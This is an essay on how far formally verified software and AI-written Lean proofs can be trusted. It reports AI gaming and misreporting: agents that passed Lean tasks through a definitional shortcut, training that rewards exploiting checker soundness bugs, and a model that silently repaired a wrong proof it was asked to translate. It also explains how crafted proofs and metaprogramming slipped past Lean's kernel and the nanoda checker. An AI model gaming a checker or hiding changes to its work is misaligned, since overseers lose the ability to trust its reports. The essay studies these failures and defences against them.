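If you compress any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. The size limit comes from the way the AI built the proof, not from compression itself, and De Moura expects a human engineer would have removed it.

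A round trip like this is what most users care about most, because a compressor that loses data is worse than useless. But as a specification it is weak. Here are two functions that do nothing:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompressSingle (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

lean-zip has been proved to recover the original data when it decompresses its own compressor's output. A compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged satisfy the same equation for data of any size, and the proof is one word long, but they never make a file smaller and cannot open a file compressed by another program. The lean-zip theorem does not cover what happens when the decompressor receives a file from another program, a damaged file, or one from an attacker.

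lean-zip has other evidence behind it. The AI also proved round trips for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib, gzip and ZIP files share, and there are proofs about the codes that DEFLATE uses and about CRC32, a checksum that detects damaged data. The do-nothing functions would fail zlib's tests at once. Those tests are an important part of the case that lean-zip reads and writes the same format as everyone else.

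Developers can also specify the format itself formally. Senjak (2018) did this for DEFLATE in Coq and also proved that a compressor and a decompressor are inverses of each other. No proof could show that the formal version matched the English standard, so Senjak tested it. Another difficulty is that the English standard does not settle every case, as Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* shows.

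ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) includes a theorem that covers more of a file format's internal detail than a round-trip theorem does. The format is Zstandard, a newer compression format whose decoder works through a table of numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol and determines which states can come next. The theorem guarantees that the table has the right size, that each symbol has the right number of states, that every step leads to a state that exists, and that, for any symbol and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that next state. Language models proved the theorem in about 20 minutes.

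Even these four properties do not determine the table. If someone shuffled its rows, all four would still hold, but the decoder would turn other people's files into nonsense. The three sample tables in the Zstandard standard, which the programmer used as ordinary tests, would very probably catch that mistake. Here the tests and the theorem protect against different errors, so both are needed.

### What 105 million runs found

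In April 2026 a researcher tried to break lean-zip and published the results on kirancodes.me as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The researcher used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. A Claude agent did the work, and the researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that it would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect misuse of memory, and also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

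After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It had found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. No theorem covered the parser. A ZIP header states how large the compressed data is, and the parser used that size without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes therefore made the program try to allocate more memory than the computer had, and crash. This is a denial-of-service vulnerability, since anyone who can send the program such a file can stop it. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the real size of the file.

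The other bug was in Lean's runtime, a body of C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime asks for $n + 24$ bytes of memory, and it computes that sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after $2^{64} - 1$. For the largest possible $n$ this gives

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \;\equiv\; 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime therefore set aside about 23 bytes but let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The excess overwrote whatever came next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of fault, called a heap overflow, to take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug.

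A ZIP file that listed the largest possible size would trigger the runtime overflow, because the parser passed the number on without checking it. This one missing comparison in the unproved parser exposed lean-zip to both problems. The runtime still needed its own repair, because a five-line Lean program could cause the same overflow without a ZIP file.

The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it first appears, because the fuzzers were looking for crashes and misuse of memory, which Lean prevents in most programs whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about them. To read an element of an array, for example, a Lean programmer has to prove that the position exists or let the program check it while running. The language therefore explains much of the result, and a compressor written in Java or safe Rust might have done as well. The round-trip theorem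 protects against losing data, which the fuzzers were not designed to detect. The researcher also did not run the same campaign against ordinary zlib, so there is no comparison like the one between CompCert and other compilers.

Readers on Hacker News argued about whether the title was fair. Several said it implied a flaw in the proof, when both bugs were in code the proof had never covered. Others replied that users run the whole program, and that someone who loses money to a heap overflow won't be comforted that it was in the runtime. The objection is fair, but an overseer has to judge the whole program, because they are deciding whether to let it open files from strangers. Fixing the runtime bug required no change to any proof, and since the bug was not in Lean's kernel, it gave no reason to doubt the theorem.

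### Where the boundary should go

Verified software has held up well where the proofs applied. In these cases, nobody reported verified code violating a correct specification once the check had actually run. The faults came from code the proofs did not cover, from errors in specifications, and from checks that people mistakenly believed had run. Specification errors are probably underreported, because fuzzing for crashes cannot find them. People found the ones in HACL* and libcrux by examining the specifications.

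The faults outside the proofs were mostly simple ones, such as a counter that was too small or a size that nobody checked. A competent reviewer could have found them, and ordinary review or testing did find several. One possible response is to prove more, which AI has made far cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that took one library's top-level requirements and a set of trusted facts, and produced all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $466.99, without changing the code that runs. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents verified 22 functions from a widely used decompression library and exposed a case of undefined behaviour in the existing C.

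Both projects still have limits. The cryptographic proofs cover the portable version of the code but not the versions that use special processor instructions, and libcrux went wrong in a similar place in 2025. In the liblzma project, people kept control of the specifications. Proofs that are easy to produce would not by themselves have prevented the failure in lean-zip's archive parser, because someone would first have had to think of requiring the parser to handle a header that gives a false size.

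In practice, verification has reduced how much people need to read and shown them where to start. For HACL*, that means reading the specifications and 1,800 lines of stubs instead of 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

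## Can the proof checker be wrong?

The guarantees of verified software all depend on the kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. A soundness bug is an error in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of something false. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, says such bugs are rare but do exist. In 2026, people using AI models found many of them.

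One false theorem is enough to ruin a proof assistant, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the kernel accepts both a statement P and its negation. Since P holds, "P or Q" holds too, whatever Q is. But P is also false, so Q must be the true one:

$$P \;\vdash\; P \lor Q, \qquad\qquad P \lor Q,\;\; \neg P \;\vdash\; Q$$

Q could be the claim that the lazy sorting program, which always returns an empty list, sorts every list correctly. The full specification for sorting would then give no protection.

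A soundness bug can let the kernel accept an invalid proof, but proofs that don't use the bug remain valid. Because the kernel accepts both kinds in the same way, an overseer who hasn't read the proofs can't tell which are valid.

### Small kernels, second checkers and Comparator

A small kernel leaves less room for mistakes. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The Lean 4 developers extended the kernel, mainly to make it faster. They added arithmetic on very large numbers, direct access to the fields of a record (projections), and nested inductive types, which are data types defined using other data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Carneiro reported that some soundness bugs were introduced in the process. All three features caused problems again in 2026.

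Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that much of this machinery doesn't belong in a kernel. Paulson created Isabelle, which constructs its data types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms. As with Lean's tactics, a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. Paulson admits that this approach is very tedious for the people who build the system, and that Isabelle has also had a few soundness bugs.

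As another defence, Lean can export a complete proof for a different program to check. The best known external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is another, written in Lean itself. A mistake in one checker will, with luck, be absent from the others.

Exporting the proof also helps against deliberate cheating. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, a feature called metaprogramming. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a blog post on LessWrong, explains that such a program can change the meaning of Lean's notation, so that what looks like a theorem is something else, or can tamper with the Lean installation on disk.

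Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, is designed for this situation. It starts from a trusted file called the challenge. De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, gives a very small one:

```lean
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks something missing. Here a solver has to supply a number, such as 38, and a proof that it is greater than 37. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and takes out only a non-executable data file that lists the definitions and proofs. If the solver has changed 37 to 7, the statement no longer matches the challenge and Comparator rejects it. But a kernel still has to check the proof, so Comparator with a single kernel is only as sound as that kernel.

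### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026 a researcher using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. But on 22 July a new Lean release fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reasonably plays down the bug, since only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

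Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The "disproof" had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

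Kumar was launching a company that uses Candle, a proof checker with its own proof of correctness, and the false disproof was part of the publicity. According to the LessWrong post, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see the cheat.

According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug on 28 July. The Lean team had a fix one hour later and released it the same day. The bug was that, when handling nested inductive types, the kernel discarded certain arguments without checking that they had the right type. Lean's front end, which turns a source file into terms for the kernel, makes this check, but Kumar's file bypassed it.

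Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could bypass the front end. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly, and the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. That seems right, since a kernel that depends on other software to filter its input has, in effect, a much larger trusted base.

After the Collatz case, the Lean team added the exploit to a public collection of tests for checkers, tightened several of the kernel's checks, and made nanoda run by default on Comparator's public website. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI also searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the repairs of 10 August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) those of 21 August. nanoda's record against these faults was mixed:

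| Fault in Lean | Fixed | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in nested types (the Collatz case) | 28 July | An outdated version accepted the proof, through a bug of its own |
| Further kernel mistakes found with OpenAI's cybersecurity model | 10 August | Caught all of them |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Accepted the false proof |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | 21 August | Caught both exploits |
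| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | 21 August | Not affected |

The trusted base of a Lean proof includes much more than the kernel's own code. The overflowing counter was in the same runtime as the memory bug that fuzzing of lean-zip exposed. It counted the places using an object, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push it past its 32-bit limit and eventually obtain a proof of False. The August release also replaced an old version of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, because its bugs could make the kernel calculate wrongly in rare cases. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits showed in September exploited Lean's string handling and didn't involve a kernel soundness bug.

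### Did nanoda share Lean's blind spot?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have criticised formal verification since 1979, and they regard the Collatz case as evidence that independent checkers don't work. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) says that nanoda missed the error because of "shared architectural blind spots", and cites Paulson for this. But Paulson, writing on 30 July, two days before de Moura's postmortem appeared, said only that nanoda had "somehow" missed it.

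The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) had already given a different account on 28 July. nanoda did not have Lean's bug but had a separate one, which its developer had recently fixed, and Kumar's proof exploited both. According to the postmortem, nanoda did check the argument that Lean skipped, but old versions did not check a name attached to a projection. The proof put a bad projection of this kind in the argument that Lean skipped. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that both bugs were available at about the same time, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

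DeMillo and Lipton are therefore wrong about this case, which affects whether a second checker is worth running. If two checkers have the same flaw, a false proof that exploits it passes both, and running the second adds nothing. If their flaws are unrelated, a proof that is wrong by accident passes both only if it happens to trigger a flaw in each. If each checker missed one accidental error in a thousand, the two together would miss about one in a million.

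That calculation is too optimistic for a proof designed to deceive. An attacker who knows a flaw in each checker can exploit both in the same proof, as Kumar did, so the odds of hitting both by chance don't matter. The attacker still has to find two flaws instead of one, and both must be unpatched at the same time. They weren't in July, because the fix for nanoda was already out when Kumar published. People running the current version therefore had the protection that a second checker is supposed to give.

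The August bug, a fault in Lean's test for propositions, would have been a better example for DeMillo and Lipton. nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited it, although Bailey had written nanoda independently. By contrast, Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of inductive types is ported from the official kernel, but the Lean team believes it did not have the August bug. Checkers can therefore share bugs, especially when one copies another. This is a reason to use several checkers with different designs.

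Paulson complains that independent checking takes a lot of resources and had never, to Paulson's knowledge, caught an error that a kernel had let through. Paulson compares it to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't start either. The comparison was fair when Paulson made it. The independent checker nanoda has since rejected several false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted, but people found those bugs by searching for them, not because nanoda had rejected a proof that anyone relied on.

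### Who checks the checker?

A second checker is also a program that might be wrong, and so is a third. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* gives the classic example of this regress. Thompson described a compiler containing hidden code. When it compiled the login program, it inserted a secret password, and when it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted a copy of the hidden code. Thompson could then delete the hidden code from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would still contain the hidden code because the previous compiler had inserted it.

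DeMillo and Lipton argue that someone who accepts an AI's proof in Lean has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system underneath and the AI's chain of reasoning. They are wrong about the last item, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the AI arrived at it. The rest of the list is accurate, and they are right to object to a claim on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

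Nobody can end the regress with certainty, but people can make an undetected error less likely at each step. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three ways to deal with doubt about a kernel: checking the proof again with an independent program, proving the kernel correct, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to check.

Proving a checker correct is an old idea. Davis and Myreen (2015) did it for the Milawa theorem prover, down to the machine code that runs it, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. Carneiro set out to do something similar for Lean with Lean4Lean. The work is still incomplete, and in July it did not cover inductive types. De Moura thinks anyone trying to finish that part would have found the Collatz bug. By then, Carneiro's work had exposed a different sort of mistake, an error in a technical lemma in Carneiro's earlier paper about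 Lean's logic. That paper's main result, that the logic is consistent, did not depend on the lemma.

De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that in October Lean began to include con-leche, a checker newer than Lean4Lean and the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, the collection has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation that makes all of it true together. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one.

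This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If the kernel wrongly accepted that proof, con-leche might have a bug after all. But this would require both a kernel failure on this particular proof and a flaw in con-leche that the false proof hid. The proof is also a single fixed object, so other checkers can examine it repeatedly.

Thompson's problem remains, since Lean's compiler and runtime turn con-leche into a running program, and either could introduce an error. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, so compiler or runtime faults would have to let the same false proof through both checkers. This protects well against accidental errors, and it makes a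 trick like Thompson's much harder, because someone would have to plant matching tricks in two unrelated compilers.

### Trusting the logic

All the software depends on the underlying logic. The proof about con-leche assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

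Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres and led the project that formalised the proof, considers this part safe. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the type theory behind Lean, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory, which would affect far more people than Lean's users.

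Hales's reassurance concerns the theory, whereas the Collatz bug was a programming error. De Moura makes the same distinction. It is less clear in practice, because Lean 4's kernel implements more than the theory in the older papers. Carneiro notes that the existing consistency proof no longer applied directly because of nested inductive types and one of the new rules for records. con-leche does much to close this gap, because its theorem is about a program that checks real Lean proofs.

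How much someone has to trust the logic also depends on the theorem. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out that consistency is enough for statements that a single checkable counterexample would refute. If Lean proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the theorem were false, there would be positive integers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$, and Lean could confirm this by arithmetic. Lean would then have proved a contradiction, which is impossible if its logic is consistent.

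The Collatz conjecture is different because a starting number could violate it by growing for ever, and there may be no finite calculation that would show this. Believing a proof of the conjecture therefore requires the stronger assumption that the logic proves only true statements of this kind.

### Repairing every proof at once

DeMillo and Lipton call the proof checker's kernel a "Single Point of Collapse". As more mathematics comes to depend on lemmas nobody has read, one false lemma in a shared library could spread errors through all of it. They expect the volume of AI-written proofs to hide most flaws.

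Once someone fixes a kernel bug, a computer can recheck every stored proof, and those that relied on the bug will fail. The objection would be serious if people had to find the flawed proofs by reading. Human refereeing has no comparable check, because correcting a mistake that one referee missed doesn't help find the mistakes that other referees missed in other papers.

The checker con-leche has already rechecked all of Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, which contains about 2.5 million lines. The check takes about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. So unless con-leche or its own proof has an unnoticed fault, none of the summer's kernel bugs has let a contradiction into Mathlib.

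The largest AI-written proofs are the hardest for people to read, and for now they are also the hardest to recheck with an external checker. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines, about four times as many as the Fermat proof, and writes that the current way of exporting proofs to external checkers does not scale to projects of this size. The Lean team is working on a more compact format and on checking proofs piece by piece.

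### An AI trained to get proofs accepted

For most of their history, proof assistants had to catch only honest mistakes. Their users wanted to prove true theorems, and kernel bugs tend to occur in unusual cases that such users have no reason to construct.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, could teach the model to exploit bugs in the checker. If the model is rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof, a false proof that passes gets the same reward as a real one. A soundness bug that allowed a proof of False would be especially useful to the model, because every statement follows from False, so the same trick would earn the reward on every task. If the model found such a bug, training would strengthen the behaviour that led to it.

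AI systems already get proofs accepted in easier ways. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof or a kernel bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a front-end bug in Lean versions before 4.20 let a tactic report success on a theorem that had not passed the ordinary kernel check. It advises anyone who trains models on Lean to use the strictest available checks when calculating the reward.

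There is much less evidence that models attack the kernel without being asked. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. But Max, a contributor to the LessWrong post, suspects that some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have been found when a model cheated during training, which is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to check.

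Max, who works in cybersecurity and formal methods, has bet $256 against Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result passes Comparator and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the proof. Both expect more soundness bugs and expect AIs to exploit them, but they disagree about whether people will notice.

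Thomas mainly argues that an exploit has to get through the data file that Comparator exports, which people can safely inspect with as many tools as they like. For example, the false data type in the Collatz proof causes an error as soon as someone writes it out again as ordinary Lean source. Hiding an exploit from every such test is much harder than fooling one kernel. This argument is persuasive for a short proof, but Thomas is more worried about an exploit hidden in a very large one, since language models can easily produce 100 million lines.

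A soundness bug is useful to a model because it lets false statements be proved, which also makes the bug fairly easy to catch during training. A developer could include some statements known to be false among the tasks. A sound checker would never accept a proof of one, so a single accepted proof would reveal the bug. The method could miss a bug if the model recognised these statements and didn't try to prove them, but it takes very little effort.

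AI has made undiscovered kernel bugs more dangerous, but also much more likely to be found. People using AI models found Lean's bugs in July and August and reported them, and Claude wrote the verified kernel that followed. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians ran con-leche on it. An overseer who receives such a proof today should run Comparator with current versions of several kernels, including a verified one. A false proof would then have to get past all of them, which is much harder than what Kumar did. It would be easier to prove a statement subtly different from the one people wanted. Max would win the bet in that case too, and Thomas admits he has thought less about that possibility.

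## Does a checked theorem say what its authors claim?

In mathematics the specification is the theorem's formal statement, and a statement can look right and still be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how far to believe such claims. Slightly rewritten, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
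  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The following statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false in Lean: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n > 2$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Excluding only the case where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero would not fix it, because $1^3 + 0^3 = 1^3$. The statement has to require that both $a$ and $b$ are positive.

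This mistake does little harm when someone is trying to prove the theorem, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. It could do more harm when an AI is asked to settle an open conjecture, because the AI could disprove a faulty version like this one in a single line. A misstated theorem can be proved only if the misstatement is true, and it is then usually weaker than the intended theorem, as the first specification of the lazy sorting program was.

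Buzzard therefore first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and then whether the code compiles. Checking that it compiles can be surprisingly hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete files, and soon ran out of memory. Buzzard made no claims about the proof until Anthropic had lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so even this outside check ran on hardware supplied by the proof's producer.

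A lecture from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, adds two more checks. One is to have Lean list the axioms a proof uses, because a proof with no gaps marked `sorry` may still use extra axioms. The other is to check whether a theorem's hypotheses can hold. For example, "if some even number greater than 2 is prime, then every number is prime" has a valid proof but is useless because its hypothesis is never true.

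### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

The Fermat proof is about as easy to judge as a 13-million-line proof can be. Anthropic reports that people wrote only one line of Lean for the run, the statement of the goal. Comparator confirmed that this line agrees with Mathlib's existing version. Anthropic also reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Claude agents wrote the statements of the other 29,500 or so theorems, and nobody needs to compare those with the literature to believe the final result. If an agent misstated a lemma and Lean still accepted the whole proof, the lemma was true as stated and strong enough for its purpose. Several famous theorems appear in the proof only in the special cases it needs, including Ribet's theorem, a key step in the original argument. Anyone who wanted Ribet's theorem in full would have to notice this, but it doesn't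 affect the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early.

In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement is much harder to check. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the theorem, each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Stating this in Lean requires defining every group on the list.

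The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Mathlib does not yet have most of the sporadic groups, so the AI-written definitions have not had Mathlib's careful human review. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Buzzard thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

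Proving the classification of finite simple groups tests the definitions used to state it. The smallest sporadic group, M11, has 7,920 elements and can be defined by a few permutations of 11 objects. If one of these permutations were wrong, they would most likely generate a much larger group, and M11 would be missing from the theorem's list. Since M11 is a finite simple group, the theorem would then be false, and a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it.

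The test does not work if the list is too long. If one definition were so loose that groups outside the intended list also satisfied it, the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove. In the extreme case, a list with the entry "any other finite simple group" would make the theorem trivial. So a successful proof is good evidence that nothing is missing from the list and much weaker evidence that every entry is right.

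Further theorems could replace much of the reading for the sporadic groups. If each definition describes one particular group, it is enough to prove that the group is simple and has the published number of elements, because no other finite simple group has that number. A reader could then check 26 numbers against a table instead of working through the constructions. Someone would still have to read the definitions of the infinite families.

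An open conjecture doesn't have this evidence. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that someone submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and with no proof to test them, a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal AI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. A referee would normally need far longer to check one. OpenAI included Lean versions of "many of the proofs"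 and promised more.

Buzzard writes that around 45% of the papers, which would be about 325, came with some Lean code, and that 290 theorems did. The two figures may differ because several papers can rely on the same theorem. Neither figure is the number of papers whose main result Lean has checked. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it.

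Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement already. The Lean file is in a folder of challenges for Comparator, which takes each challenge as given, so someone has to compare the challenge with the paper to find the difference.

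OpenAI did not claim that the code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company went ahead with the release while some of the formalisations were incomplete. He has no reason to think the remaining code would fail the checks, but he does think that in many cases nobody has done them systematically. This fairly describes the release as of November, so a paper's having Lean code is not yet a reason to believe its main theorem.

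OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. The papers with Lean code are probably safer, since a proof checker would catch a sign error in any proof it was given. But these withdrawals are hardly evidence of that, because all three came from a single mistake and more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

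### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

Many AI-written results now come with two proofs, an ordinary one for people to read and a Lean one for a computer to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean check does not necessarily cover the ordinary proof, though readers may assume it does.

One experiment uses the theorem that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is non-negative whenever $x \ge -1$. GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof, which factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked to write the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because at $x = 0$ it gives −1, while $p(0) = 1$. The model instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would conclude that the original proof was correct.

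This happens because in autoformalisation, where AI translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, the AI usually revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it as a proof of the stated theorem. Nothing in this process checks that the proof still follows the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by replacing it.

Bastounis and colleagues then turn to OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Whether this can happen was one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. The written proof and the Lean proof differ in several places. One is a lemma about undoing a derivative $N$, taken in a fixed direction on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Write $\|F\|_{C^r}$ for the largest size reached by the function $F$ or any of its derivatives up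 to order $r$. The paper and the Lean code respectively give

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad\qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

where $C_m$ and $K_m$ do not depend on $F$. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of $F$.

Both bounds come from splitting $F$ into waves of different frequencies $k$. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies a wave by at most about $|k|^m$, and undoing $N$ costs at most another factor of about $|k|$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave's coefficient is at most about $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Each wave therefore contributes at most about

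$$|k|^m \cdot |k| \cdot |k|^{-(m+4)} = |k|^{-3}$$

and the sum of these terms over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite. The paper's count is fine here. The Lean proof reuses a more general lemma that leaves terms of size $|k|^{-4}$, and so requires a fifth extra derivative. This did no harm, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order and Lean accepted the rest of the proof with the weaker bound.

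A second, deeper difference is in the proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using only the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities in a certain region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. To reach its bound, the paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses only an easier special case.

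Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. But they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't dispute OpenAI's formal statement of the main result. A wrong translation of the proof does not undermine a correctly stated theorem. The risk is to people who use other parts of the paper. A mathematician who cites the four-derivative bound, for instance, is relying on something Lean has not checked.

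People who formalise proofs by hand also change the argument. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a sphere-packing project that replaced a technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument that was easier to formalise. Lee also recommends formalising a proof one is unsure of, to see whether it breaks. The polynomial example shows that this test can fail when an AI does the formalising, because the AI may repair the proof without mentioning it. An AI used for this test should report every change it makes to the original proof.

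### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Their argument uses texts that define something which may not exist.

Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial $p$ and defines $n$ as the least natural number for which $p(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets $r = 1/(n+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an $n$ exists. In general, deciding whether even one such equation has a solution is as hard as the halting problem. Here one has to decide whether at least one of infinitely many equations has no solution. No program could do that for every polynomial, even with access to a solver for the halting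 problem.

In one of their examples, the polynomial is $x_1 + x_2 - n$. The equation always has a solution, $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the number that the textbook defines does not exist. But a translation into Lean can use a standard function, `sInf`, that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. This makes $n$ equal to 0 and $r$ equal to 1. The checker then confirms that $(1+1)^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$, which is a true statement about the default value, even though the textbook's statement refers to no number.

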